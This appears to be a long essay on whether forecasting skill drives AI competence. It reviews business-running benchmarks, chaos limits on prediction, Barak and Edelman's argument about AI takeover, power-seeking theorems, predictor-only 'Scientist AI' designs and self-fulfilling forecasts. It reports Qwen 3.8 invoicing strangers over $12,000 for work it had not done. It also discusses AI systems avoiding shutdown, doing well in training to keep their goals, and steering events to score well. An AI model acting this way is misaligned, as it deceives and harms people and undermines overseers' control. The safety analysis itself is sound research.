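In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models had to come up with their own businesses rather than run a vending machine. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five real companies, with $1,000 for each company and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money when the test ended in early December. One company, which sold same-day funeral programmes, made two sales and lost $503. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per company, although none of its companies made a sale.

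A model that refused to start any company would have lost no money and ranked above all the others. GPT-6.2 Astra spent only $65 per company on advertising. It may have foreseen how badly the businesses would do, or it may just have done very little, and Andon Labs' ranking doesn't show which. A person might not have made a profit in 77 hours either.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment that went worse. Seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices. Almost every model paused itself for most of the time, one of them for more than 40 hours in a row. That pause took up more than half of the available time, although waiting can be sensible if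 an agent expects customers to reply.

These results are poor for systems from the same generation as the ones that forecast well, but they are only moderate evidence against the sufficiency version of the thesis. Nobody scored the models' forecasts about their own businesses, and being good at forecasting whether a central bank will cut rates may have little to do with being good at forecasting whether anyone will buy a funeral programme from an unknown website. A defender of the thesis can reasonably say that the models failed because they predicted their customers badly.

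### Advice and office work

If AI systems are good at judging business ideas but bad at running businesses, people might do well by taking their advice. Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested this with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Randomly chosen owners could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp, while the others received a standard business guide. The assistant had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, and those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

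The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. Struggling owners seem to have relied more on generic ideas, such as cutting prices and buying advertisements. This fits the economists' argument that judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, because the same assistant helped only the people who could tell which suggestions suited their business. But choosing well among suggestions requires predicting what each would do, so the stronger owners may just have been better at predicting. GPT-4 was also a much weaker forecaster than the systems of 2026, and it gave general advice rather than probabilities, so the trial doesn't show what excellent forecasts would have done for these owners.

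Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, graded by the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In October the best models scored 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard on any task drawn from Epoch's work, although two Claude models equalled a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble picking out the most important findings and preferred their own work to better work by people.

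Reusing old ideas is a weakness in generating options. A model's preference for its own inferior work is closer to a weakness in prediction, because a model that misjudges its own draft will also mispredict how a reader will receive it. Epoch's test did not measure how much each weakness contributed.

### Comparing the rankings

Among the few AI models with public scores for both forecasting and running a business, the two rankings don't agree well. They should agree if forecasting skill explains most of the difference in competence between AI systems. In November 2025, Google published results for several models on Vending-Bench 2, which tests how well a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had just made the best predictions in a test on Kickstarter projects, turned its $500 into only $574. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made $3,839, although Claude models ranked near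 the bottom in the Kickstarter test.

Metaculus ran 65 forecasting bots on different models with the same prompt. In spring 2026, GPT-5.1 came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 second. In the vending simulation, however, GPT-5.1 made $1,473, less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between their Metaculus scores is well within the margin of error, so this is a weaker counterexample than Gemini.

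Models' results also vary between forecasting tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very well on Metaculus questions but badly on Kickstarter projects, perhaps because the Metaculus bots could search the news while the models in the Kickstarter test had only short summaries. Results on the performance tests are no more consistent. Hong reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points on Epoch's work, but Fable lost more money than Astra in the test of real businesses. Forecasting well and getting things done may each involve several skills, and a model that is strong in one of them may be weak in another.

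Some of the disagreement is noise. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated their tournament with 26 other projects, the correlation between the models' results in the two rounds was only about 0.54. With that much noise, even a perfect link between forecasting and performance would produce a correlation of at most about 0.73. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. Because so few models have scores on both kinds of test, we can't conclude that there is no link, only that it isn't strong enough to be obvious.

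Forecasting and performance have improved together. The best result on Vending-Bench 2 rose from $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later, while the gap between bots and professional forecasters almost disappeared. We would expect this if prediction were the core skill behind general agency. But models also became much better at mathematics and programming over the same period, so the trend may reflect a general improvement that includes forecasting. Csaszar and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a very hard exam of expert knowledge and reasoning also tended to predict the ventures better. If general reasoning ability improves both forecasts and business decisions, the two will rise together even if neither causes the other.

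The best forecasters are also different systems from the agents that run shops. The top entrants in forecasting tournaments combine a model with software for searching and for combining and adjusting forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that this software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. None of the business tests used these entrants, so the models in those tests may forecast less well than the software-assisted systems behind the parity results.

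### What a proper test would need

A proper test would measure the same system, with the same tools, as a forecaster and as an agent, and would score its forecasts about its own options. A simulated business suits this well because researchers can copy it at any point. Each simulated week, the agent would list the orders and prices it was considering and forecast its bank balance a month later under each. The researchers would then run each option in a separate copy and score all the forecasts, including those for options the agent rejected. A survey of managers can't do this because nobody can observe what would have happened if a real firm had chosen differently.

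The researchers could also improve one part of the agent at a time. Suppose an agent ends the year with $10,000, but ends with $14,000 when software makes it take whichever option it forecasts to be best. The extra $4,000 is the cost of its belief-action gap. Accurate forecasts for the same options might then raise the total to $25,000, and adding options from an experienced shopkeeper might raise it to $60,000. In that case, finding good options would matter most, followed by prediction and then acting on beliefs. The researchers would have to try the changes in several orders, because the order could affect how much each one adds. For example, a good forecast is worth more when there are good options to choose from.

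They would also need many more runs than the usual five or six. On the Andon Labs leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the margins of error are $2,094 and $1,181. Experienced people should run the same simulated business, because without them nobody knows whether $15,515 is a poor or respectable result.

The Kenyan trial offers a useful design for a study of real businesses. Researchers could ask owners to write down several plans they are considering, then give a random half of the owners a strong AI system's forecasts of what each plan would earn. The other half would receive no forecasts. If the first group earned much more, that would be direct evidence that better prediction makes people more competent. If it earned about the same even though the forecasts proved accurate, that would be strong evidence against the variation version, at least for small firms.

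## How far ahead anyone can predict

An owner in a trial like that could ask what a plan will earn next month or in ten years, and the second question is harder for every forecaster. Part of the difficulty is a lack of skill, which a better AI system could overcome. The rest comes from unpredictability in the world itself, which no amount of skill can remove. If strategic competence depends largely on prediction, this unpredictability limits the competence of every agent, however intelligent.

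### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, worked out such a limit for a simplified game of pinball. Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. Each disc has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two discs is 5 cm. The ball bounces off the discs without losing speed, and the player wants to keep it between them for as long as possible. Simple geometry determines the ball's path, so the player only has to worry about exactly where it starts.

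Two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. They hit a disc of radius R at slightly different points, where its surface faces in directions that differ by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap L to the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. Here 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about a ball's position by at least five.

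If the player knows the starting position to within 10^−10 m, about the width of an atom, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5^12 × 10^−10 m, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disc.

Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If the starting uncertainty is ε, the number of bounces before it grows to 2.4 cm is

N = log(2.4 cm / ε) / log 5.

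Dividing ε by five adds one bounce. Measuring a million times more precisely adds log(1,000,000)/log 5, or about 8.6 bounces.

| Starting uncertainty | Bounces before it reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| An atom's width | 12.0 |
| A millionth of an atom's width | 20.6 |

AI Impacts treats an atom's width as a limit that quantum mechanics imposes. For an 80-gram steel ball, the uncertainty principle allows a precision of about 10^−17 m, though heat and rough surfaces would limit the prediction long before that. The correction makes little difference, because ten million times more precision lets us predict only ten more bounces.

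Systems that amplify small uncertainties in this way are called chaotic. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits how good even a mind with unlimited thinking power could be at some skills. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. For example, past records can tell us how often it rains in a given month, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain on a particular day of that month next year.

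### Is two weeks the limit for weather?

Heninger and Johnson's main practical example is weather. They write that simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages do better. Meteorologists usually put the limit at about two weeks, which comes from a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenge that figure in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model, to forecast the weather of 2020 in retrospect. For each starting time, they repeatedly adjusted the initial conditions to bring the forecast closer to the weather that followed. These adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts still had some skill at 33 days.

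This method cannot produce a real 33-day forecast, because finding the right initial conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Some of the adjustments probably also compensated for flaws in GraphCast, since the same initial conditions reduced the error of another model, Pangu-Weather, by 21% at best. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent small-scale weather, whose fast-growing errors are the usual argument for a two-week limit. The study is still a reason to be careful about declaring limits, since one that seems fundamental may partly reflect poor data and models.

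The limit is even harder to find in business and politics, because nobody has equations for calculating it. In markets, patterns also tend to disappear because traders look for them and respond to them, as AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) notes.

### Barak and Edelman's argument

In 2022 Barak and Edelman used limits of this kind to argue that an AI system with long-term goals of its own would probably not overpower humanity. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical jobs, and they assume for the sake of argument that someone could build a system that carries out strategies over years. They doubt that it would have a decisive advantage. Their reasoning about prediction goes roughly as follows:

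1. A sophisticated forecaster easily beats a simple rule over short periods. As the horizon grows, both get worse, until the sophisticated forecaster does no better than the rule.
2. Long-term strategy depends on distant forecasts, so extra intelligence helps a chief executive less than it helps an engineer.
3. The people who lead companies and countries fit this pattern. If processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, and Swedish army scores show that they don't.
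4. People will have AI too. A long-horizon AI system would have to beat people who use short-horizon AI, meaning systems whose work others can check without waiting years for the outcome.
5. Since intelligence adds little at long horizons, people with that help could hold their own.

Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could check whether market share rose. To outcompete the human, the AI chief executive would need strategies more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which may be justifiable only by working through a huge number of possible moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman think the real world is too unpredictable for such strategies to work.

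The pinball calculation supports the first step, with two amendments from AI Impacts. First, the horizon should depend on how chaotic a system is as well as on time, since astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead but nobody can predict a few seconds of pinball. Second, the benefit of more intelligence falls as the horizon lengthens, but the intelligence needed to do as well as possible may not, because finding the best rule of thumb for an unpredictable system may itself be very hard.

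In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, Vanessa Kosoy objected that chaos theory mostly describes systems that stay within bounds, while wealth and technology keep growing. Suppose one firm earns 5% a year on its capital and another earns 7%, and both reinvest everything. After 30 years the first has grown 4.3 times and the second 7.6 times, so a small early advantage has become large. Barak replied that steady growth belongs to the predictable part of the world, which a simple rule describes about as well as a complex one. That is true of forecasting growth already under way, but if finding the investments that earn 7% takes skill, that skill is worth more over a longer horizon.

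The third step is weak for a reason given in another comment on the essay. When a job requires several qualities, the people selected for it will have less of each, on average, than if they had been selected for that quality alone. Suppose a board scores 1,000 candidates on ten unrelated and equally important qualities, including intelligence, and chooses the one with the highest total. On average, the winner's intelligence will be only about one standard deviation above the mean, close to the 0.85 for heads of large Swedish firms. So the Swedish scores don't show that more intelligence wouldn't help someone who had the other qualities.

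### What training has to do with it

Several of Barak and Edelman's claims are about how developers train AI and don't follow from limits on prediction. They say reinforcement learning gets much harder when the reward comes late. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, an agent reaches a reward 100 steps away in 37% of attempts and one 1,000 steps away in 0.004%. At 1,000 steps, it almost never has a success to learn from. Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train powerful systems on short tasks, and argue that such a system will reliably develop a long-term goal only if that goal is connected to doing well in training.

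One commenter answers that almost any long-term goal could have that connection. A system with a distant goal would have a reason to do well in training, so that training would not change that goal. Barak and Edelman consider this possible but speculative.

The claims about training could be true without the claims about prediction, and vice versa. Training an agent on distant rewards could be hard even in a perfectly predictable world, and training could still produce a system with long-term goals in a chaotic world, though the system would be bad at achieving them. Only the claims about prediction bear on the prediction thesis, and the main replies to them concern whether an agent needs distant forecasts at all.

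### Avoiding what nobody can predict

Some people are much better at real pinball than others, although none of them can predict a dozen bounces ahead. AI Impacts explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the board. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores well and brings the ball back. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* says AI could likewise look for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things".

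Suppose a promoter has to book a venue a year before a concert. An open field earns 100 if the day is dry and loses 60 if it rains, which happens 30% of the time. A hall earns 70 in any weather.

| Average profit | No forecast | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter considers only the field | 52 | 70 |
| Promoter considers the field and the hall | 70 | 91 |

Thinking of the hall is worth 18 to a promoter without a forecast. Perfect foresight is worth the same amount to a promoter who considers only the field. A promoter who thinks of the hall still has to predict that its roof will keep the rain off, so the example doesn't challenge the necessity version of the thesis. But it counts against the variation version, because two promoters with the same knowledge of the weather can earn very different amounts.

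The reply has limits too. On dry days, the hall is worth 30 less than the best option, and some problems have no option that works in every case. A political party, for example, can't find a plan that wins an election however people vote.

Unpredictability also rules out some kinds of plan more firmly than others. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which an AI system changes one person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories for killing everyone. No intelligence could foresee every link in such a chain. But a commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay points out that a system unable to plan this way could choose something short and simple that it excels at, such as breaking into computers. Barak replies that hacking is a well-specified task with results people can check, so short-horizon AI should be good at it too. He and Edelman hope that such systems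 will help people build much more secure software.

### Correcting course

An agent can also act, see what happens and adjust. Suppose the pinball player can nudge the ball between bounces to put it back on course to within 0.01 mm. After one bounce the uncertainty grows to 0.05 mm, and another nudge reduces it to 0.01 mm again. The player can repeat this indefinitely and never has to predict more than one bounce ahead.

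The nudges must come often enough to keep the ball from escaping. A player who can intervene only after every third bounce faces an uncertainty of 1.25 mm. After six bounces, the uncertainty would be about 16 cm, and the ball would probably have escaped. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would likewise have to adjust their efforts every day.

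This weakens the second step of Barak and Edelman's argument, because pursuing a distant goal doesn't always require long-range forecasts. It also supports their conclusion, because if long-term success comes from a series of good short-term corrections, people with short-horizon AI can make those corrections too. But the advantage goes to whoever notices and responds to a problem first, which could favour an AI system that checks its results every minute over a board that meets every month.

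Correcting a prediction later doesn't help when the decision based on it is hard to reverse. A firm that spends three years building a factory learns whether customers want the product only after it has spent the money.

### Making the world more predictable

Another reply is that an agent can change its surroundings to make them easier to predict. One commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* describes chaotic systems as "steerable", because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. In the pinball game, moving the ball by an atom's width at the start changes its position by 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. But the bounces amplify any error in the player's estimate of the starting position just as much, so a player who doesn't know that position to better than an atom's width can't tell which push would send the ball to the right place.

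Removing the source of the uncertainty works better. Imagine a caterer who sells meals for 10 each that cost 5 to make, and who gets either 50 or 150 customers a day, with equal odds. The average profit is 250 a day whether the caterer cooks 50 meals, 150, or any number in between. A perfect forecast would raise it to 500. If a nearby office agrees to buy exactly 100 meals a day at 9 each, and the caterer serves only the office, the profit is 400 every day without any improvement in forecasting.

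The contract gets the caterer 60% of the benefit of perfect foresight, but the caterer has to accept a lower price. It also works only if the office agrees to the deal and keeps to it. Other agents often have reasons to resist control, and another commenter argues that they can do so without being especially clever. They can react quickly enough to undo small interventions before the effects build up, or make some of their choices at random so that nobody can steer them by predicting those choices.

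### Predicting better than a rival

In a contest, an agent only has to predict better than its opponent. If two people bet on where a pinball will go, and one can measure its starting position to a micrometre and the other to an atom's width, both know where it will be after three bounces and neither has any idea after 15. The person with the better measurement wins bets only from about the seventh bounce to the twelfth.

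Barak and Edelman make much the same point by citing Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for research on superforecasters. Tetlock advises forecasters to focus on questions that a rule of thumb can't answer but on which it is still possible to beat chance.

Within that middle range, a small advantage can be enough if the agent can use it often. Someone who wins 52% of even bets has an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets, but only a 53% chance after three. Relative advantage should therefore matter much more to a trader than to a chief executive whose success depends on a few big decisions. An AI system that ran hundreds of small businesses at once would be more like the trader.

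### A prediction about AI forecasters

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in both areas can't be eliminated because the events are partly random, and that people already perform close to the limit.

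The Brier score shows what this means. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a 70% chance, it is 0.21, and nobody can score better on average. A forecaster who says 60% will average 0.22. That difference would stand out clearly from chance only after about 340 independent questions of this kind.

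But a forecaster can score close to the best possible and still be at a serious disadvantage. Suppose this forecaster sells bets on such events for 60 cents each, and each bet pays a dollar if the event happens. A rival who knows the true probability will buy them and make an average of 10 cents per bet, a 17% return. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people are near the limit, the remaining gap could be valuable to an agent that competes with people.

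So far the prediction has narrowly held up. The best AI systems have matched superforecasters and professionals without clearly surpassing them, and the Forecasting Research Institute describes its results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". Early scores put 17 AI entries ahead of the superforecasters on questions about published data series, but AI systems benefit there from being able to look up a lot of data. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be, but it is too early to say that the one about forecasting has been.

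Parity between AI and human forecasters is also weak evidence that people are near the limit of prediction. AI forecasters would be level with people for a while even if they were on their way to becoming much better. If people are near the limit, the scores of the best systems should level off at about the human level. In Wilson's results, the bots gained rapidly on professionals and then slowed in summer 2026, but one season is too short to distinguish a ceiling from a pause. Testing the original prediction would also require separate scores for geopolitics and a comparison with teams of people who have their own AI tools, and these results include neither.

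Parity may not extend to conditional questions, such as what would happen if an agent took a certain action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters at this. The institute's researchers are now using a version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes. If AI systems are still improving at conditional questions, their competence could rise even after their scores on ordinary questions stop improving.

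### From limits on foresight to limits on change

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that does not depend on whether AI becomes better than people at forecasting. They regard advanced AI as a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress will. They want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient to whatever harm AI does cause.

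Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. Their distinction resembles Barak and Edelman's between short-term and long-term work, but it depends on how easily someone can judge the result. A proof that takes months to find may still be easy to check, while the value of a research direction may stay unclear for years.

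Their example of a bottleneck is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. An agent that adjusts its plan as results come in can't move faster than those results arrive. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents developers from testing drugs in computer simulations instead. If simulations became accurate enough for regulators to accept them in place of some trials, better prediction would shorten the wait.

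## What it means for the risk that AI systems seek power

Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, options or influence because they help with many goals. An AI system can notice that money, computing power or freedom from interference would help it without being able to predict events ten years ahead. The worry is that a system with the wrong goals would seek power at people's expense and resist their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith (2021) set out a widely discussed version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised the estimate to more than 10%.

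The argument concerns systems that meet three conditions:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model is accurate enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

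Strategic awareness is mostly a predictive ability. Carlsmith's rough test is whether a system could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go program AlphaGo fails the test because its model covers only the board. Today's language models can discuss both questions at length, but Carlsmith also requires a system to use this knowledge when it plans, and some models fail to act on knowledge they have.

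The other two conditions, agentic planning and advanced capability, require more than prediction. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is not an agentic planner, in Carlsmith's sense, unless it chose the plan to further some objective. The prediction thesis is about how much of advanced capability comes from prediction.

### Why believed options matter

The idea that power is useful for many different goals has some mathematical support. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied which choices are best for most possible reward functions. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches. The left branch leads only to shutdown, and the right branch leads to a choice of three other end states. The agent will stay for ever in whichever end state it picks, so only the reward there matters in the long run.

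If each of the four end states gets a reward drawn at random from the same range, each is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four are on the right, so an agent that knows the map will go right with probability 3/4. If the right branch had 99 end states, the probability would be 99%. The agent usually avoids shutdown, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because shutdown is only one of several outcomes and another is usually better.

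Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

(1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the total reward a perfect agent would collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s at the start, γ is the discount factor, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step. If each end state's reward is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, a position that leads to one end state has a power of 0.5, the average of a single draw, and one that offers a choice of three has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three draws.

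The theorem holds for any set of rewards, whether or not they are random. Of all the ways to shuffle those rewards among the states, at least as many favour the larger set of end states as favour the smaller. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), strengthens this for a small world in which the agent can avoid shutdown by staying in one of several other states. There, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the shuffles.

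All this assumes that the agent knows where each branch leads. Suppose it believes the right branch has only one end state because it hasn't discovered the other two. It then compares one random reward with another and goes right half the time. Once it learns about the two missing states, it goes right 75% of the time, even though its goals haven't changed. Power-seeking here depends on the options the agent believes it has, so a more accurate model of the world can make a system seek power more often.

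Prediction alone doesn't give an agent a goal. If an agent's reward happens to be highest for shutdown, even a perfect model of the world would only help it get itself shut down.

### From more options to catastrophe

Turner and colleagues proved their theorem for agents that act perfectly in finite worlds they can see completely. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power, as they define it, takes power from others.

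Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this gap is serious. An argument for catastrophe has to show both that power would be useful to AI agents and that they would want it badly enough to permanently disempower humanity. By comparison, money would help most people achieve their goals, but most wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and about others.

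Thorstad also objects to counting end states. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states, the rest of the world has three, and each state has a random reward, the agent will enter Dreamland 97% of the time. That solution to the problem of dangerous AI is too easy to be plausible. One reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much the same. If they all have the same reward, Dreamland counts as one outcome out of four, and the agent enters it only 25% of the time. But then we can't conclude much from the number of states until we know which differences the agent cares about.

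An agent's values don't come from a random shuffle, either. A person who sees an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. A crime isn't likely just because most ways of shuffling that person's values among these acts would favour one. Thorstad expects a superintelligent system to learn about morality much as people do, and notes that GPT-4o, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for the sake of research.

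The objection to counting is convincing, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a trained system is to seek power. The evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker. A model's answer about an imaginary case shows that it can identify what people consider wrong, which doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly. The risk therefore depends heavily on what goals training produces, which is a separate question from how well a system predicts. Better prediction makes a system more effective at pursuing whatever goals it has, and a system whose goals include people's wellbeing might use it to avoid harming them.

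### Systems built only to predict

If prediction doesn't supply a goal, one way to avoid power-seeking is to build AI systems that only predict. Researchers call a system that answers questions but does not pursue goals an oracle. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a design called Scientist AI. The design combines a world model, which produces theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI could help human scientists and check the actions that other AI agents propose.

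In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue that agency depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (what a system is able to do). They therefore want to limit the last two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

Ordinary language models make poor oracles because they learn to continue text by people, who have their own goals. A model that learns to write like someone afraid of dying may also learn to act that way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes to prevent this by labelling the training data to show who said what. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The predictor would likewise treat a plea not to be switched off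 as evidence about its author instead of an example to copy.

The second safeguard is to train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward or select a version of it because of what happened after it gave an answer. A system that has never been rewarded for influencing events is less likely to learn to do so.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that very few predictors would do this by accident. They express the argument as a bound:

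chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the data equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million. The inequality is simple algebra, but the safety case depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect this but no measurements. They also don't provide a working method for labelling the data, and their argument doesn't cover misuse by people or honest mistakes.

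### How a predictor becomes an agent

Even a predictor with no goals can become part of an agent. All it takes is a short program that repeats four steps:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor what would follow from each.
3. Score the predicted results by how well they serve a goal.
4. Carry out the action with the best score.

The program chooses as the textbook agent described earlier does, except that it considers only the actions on its list. The predictor still only answers questions, but the whole system now pursues an objective using a model of the world, which meets Carlsmith's condition of agentic planning. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent even though the predictor isn't, and they leave the safety of such systems to other work. In *Introducing LawZero*, which presents the organisation behind Scientist AI, Bengio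 describes his hope of using Scientist AI as a foundation for designing safe agents.

A guardrail uses the same predictions to block actions instead of choosing them. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes to install a software patch, and a predictor can forecast the likely consequences. In the 2026 design, the system withholds an output if releasing it would raise the odds of harm by more than a set factor. If release would raise the risk from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold, so a system with a fivefold limit would withhold the output. But someone who reversed the rule could use the same predictor to search for the most harmful action.

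How much safety we gain by leaving out the loop depends on whether good predictions are sufficient for competence. If they are, the loop is easy to build, and anyone with unrestricted access to an excellent predictor could quickly turn it into an excellent agent. The predictor's safety would then depend mainly on who could use it and for what. If good predictions aren't sufficient, adding the loop might produce only a mediocre agent, because the program would overlook good actions or fail to work out the value of distant results. That would make the predictor less dangerous if misused, but it would also give companies a reason to train agents directly on results, the kind of training Bengio and colleagues want to avoid.

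The evidence so far is mixed. A program that only compared predicted costs beat the language models at managing stock, but it didn't have to come up with its own options. Nobody has tested whether a predictor as good as a superforecaster would have kept the AI-run businesses from losing money.

The variation version of the claim, that stronger agents are mainly better predictors, matters more for guardrails. If it is true, a guardrail that predicts less well than the agent it checks will miss dangers that the agent foresees. If stronger agents are instead mainly better at finding options, the guardrail's task is easier, because it only has to judge the actions the agent proposes.

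### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor can also affect the world without any loop, because people react to its forecasts. If a trusted AI system publicly predicts that a bank is about to fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after people react to it.

Suppose a system's public forecast affects the risk of a bank run. If it announces 40%, enough customers stay calm to keep the risk at 40%, but if it announces 99%, nearly everyone panics and the risk becomes 99%. Either forecast would be honest, but their expected Brier scores are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Lower scores are better, so a system that maximises accuracy will announce 99% and make a run almost certain.

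The most accurate forecast may not even be honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a forecast p makes the true probability of a bank run

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, because f(p) = p at those points. The table also shows the expected Brier scores and two forecasts that are not self-consistent.

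| Forecast of a run | True probability after the forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain. This exaggerates the risk, but it scares so many customers that the exaggeration reduces the score only slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent.

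Training on past events doesn't directly reward a system for steering events to make its forecasts more accurate, because no forecast can change the past. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes several ways this behaviour could still arise. A system might learn to search for whichever answer has the best expected score. Companies might keep the systems that prove most accurate after release. Or a system trained only on history might start to steer events once it knows that people will act on its answers. Hudson points out that in the worst case this could threaten human survival, because people are easier to predict when they are dead.

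*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests a simple test. Researchers ask a model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, once after telling it that they will do whatever it predicts and once after telling it that they will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple, predictable experiments only in the first case, it may be choosing its predictions for their effects.

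### Proposed remedies

As one remedy, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose asking the AI system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system then gains nothing by causing a bank run. But its forecast may be wrong about the real world if people hear it and react.

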